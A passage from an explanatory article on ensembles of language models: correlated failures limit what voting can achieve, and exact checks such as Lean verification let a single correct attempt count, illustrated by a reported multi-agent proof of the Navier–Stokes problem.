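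In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, and more correct answers on nine. On the exception, the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, and left 5.5 more questions without a majority. As with SilentGuard, most of the avoided errors became abstentions.

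A vote can't produce an answer that none of the voters gave. So if all the models are wrong on a share $\beta$ of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than $1 - \beta$ of the time (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). All 67 models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, which puts the limit at about 95%, though the estimate is rough because there were so few shared failures. Chen also proves that $\beta$ can't be calculated from the correlation between pairs of models alone, so a developer has to count the shared failures directly.

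Most systems stay well below this limit because they can't identify which model is right. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly 98.4% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the vote. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but the gap is still large. Having another model choose doesn't necessarily close it. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini each question and a description of every model's strengths and had it pick a model to answer, it always picked the one with the best overall score.

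### When one right answer is enough

If code can recognise a right answer, the system can use it even when most other attempts disagree. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. A vote would be useless because the right answers would be a tiny minority. But with an exact check, 10,000 independent attempts would almost certainly include at least one that passes. Shared mistakes would still lower the chance of finding a solution, but they couldn't cause the system to accept a wrong one.

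Mathematics has such a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit under a smooth outside force. This solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working in parallel found the proof in 88 hours, sending each other 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

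OpenAI had some groups try to prove that flows always stay smooth and others try to prove that they can break down. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later shared the most useful findings between them. Many of those findings must have contained mistakes or led nowhere. They added to the computing cost, which an OpenAI researcher put at several million dollars, but a proof that Lean accepted could not contain their errors.

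The check covers only the statement written in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to confirm that this statement means the same as the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. Similarly, SilentGuard can test whether a count fits the agent's query but not whether the query fits the user's question.

The proof shows how much a large group of agents can achieve when a result counts only if it passes an exact check, but it doesn't establish that dividing the work was better than using a single agent. The system ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the company hasn't reported what one agent with that model could do with the same 130 billion tokens.
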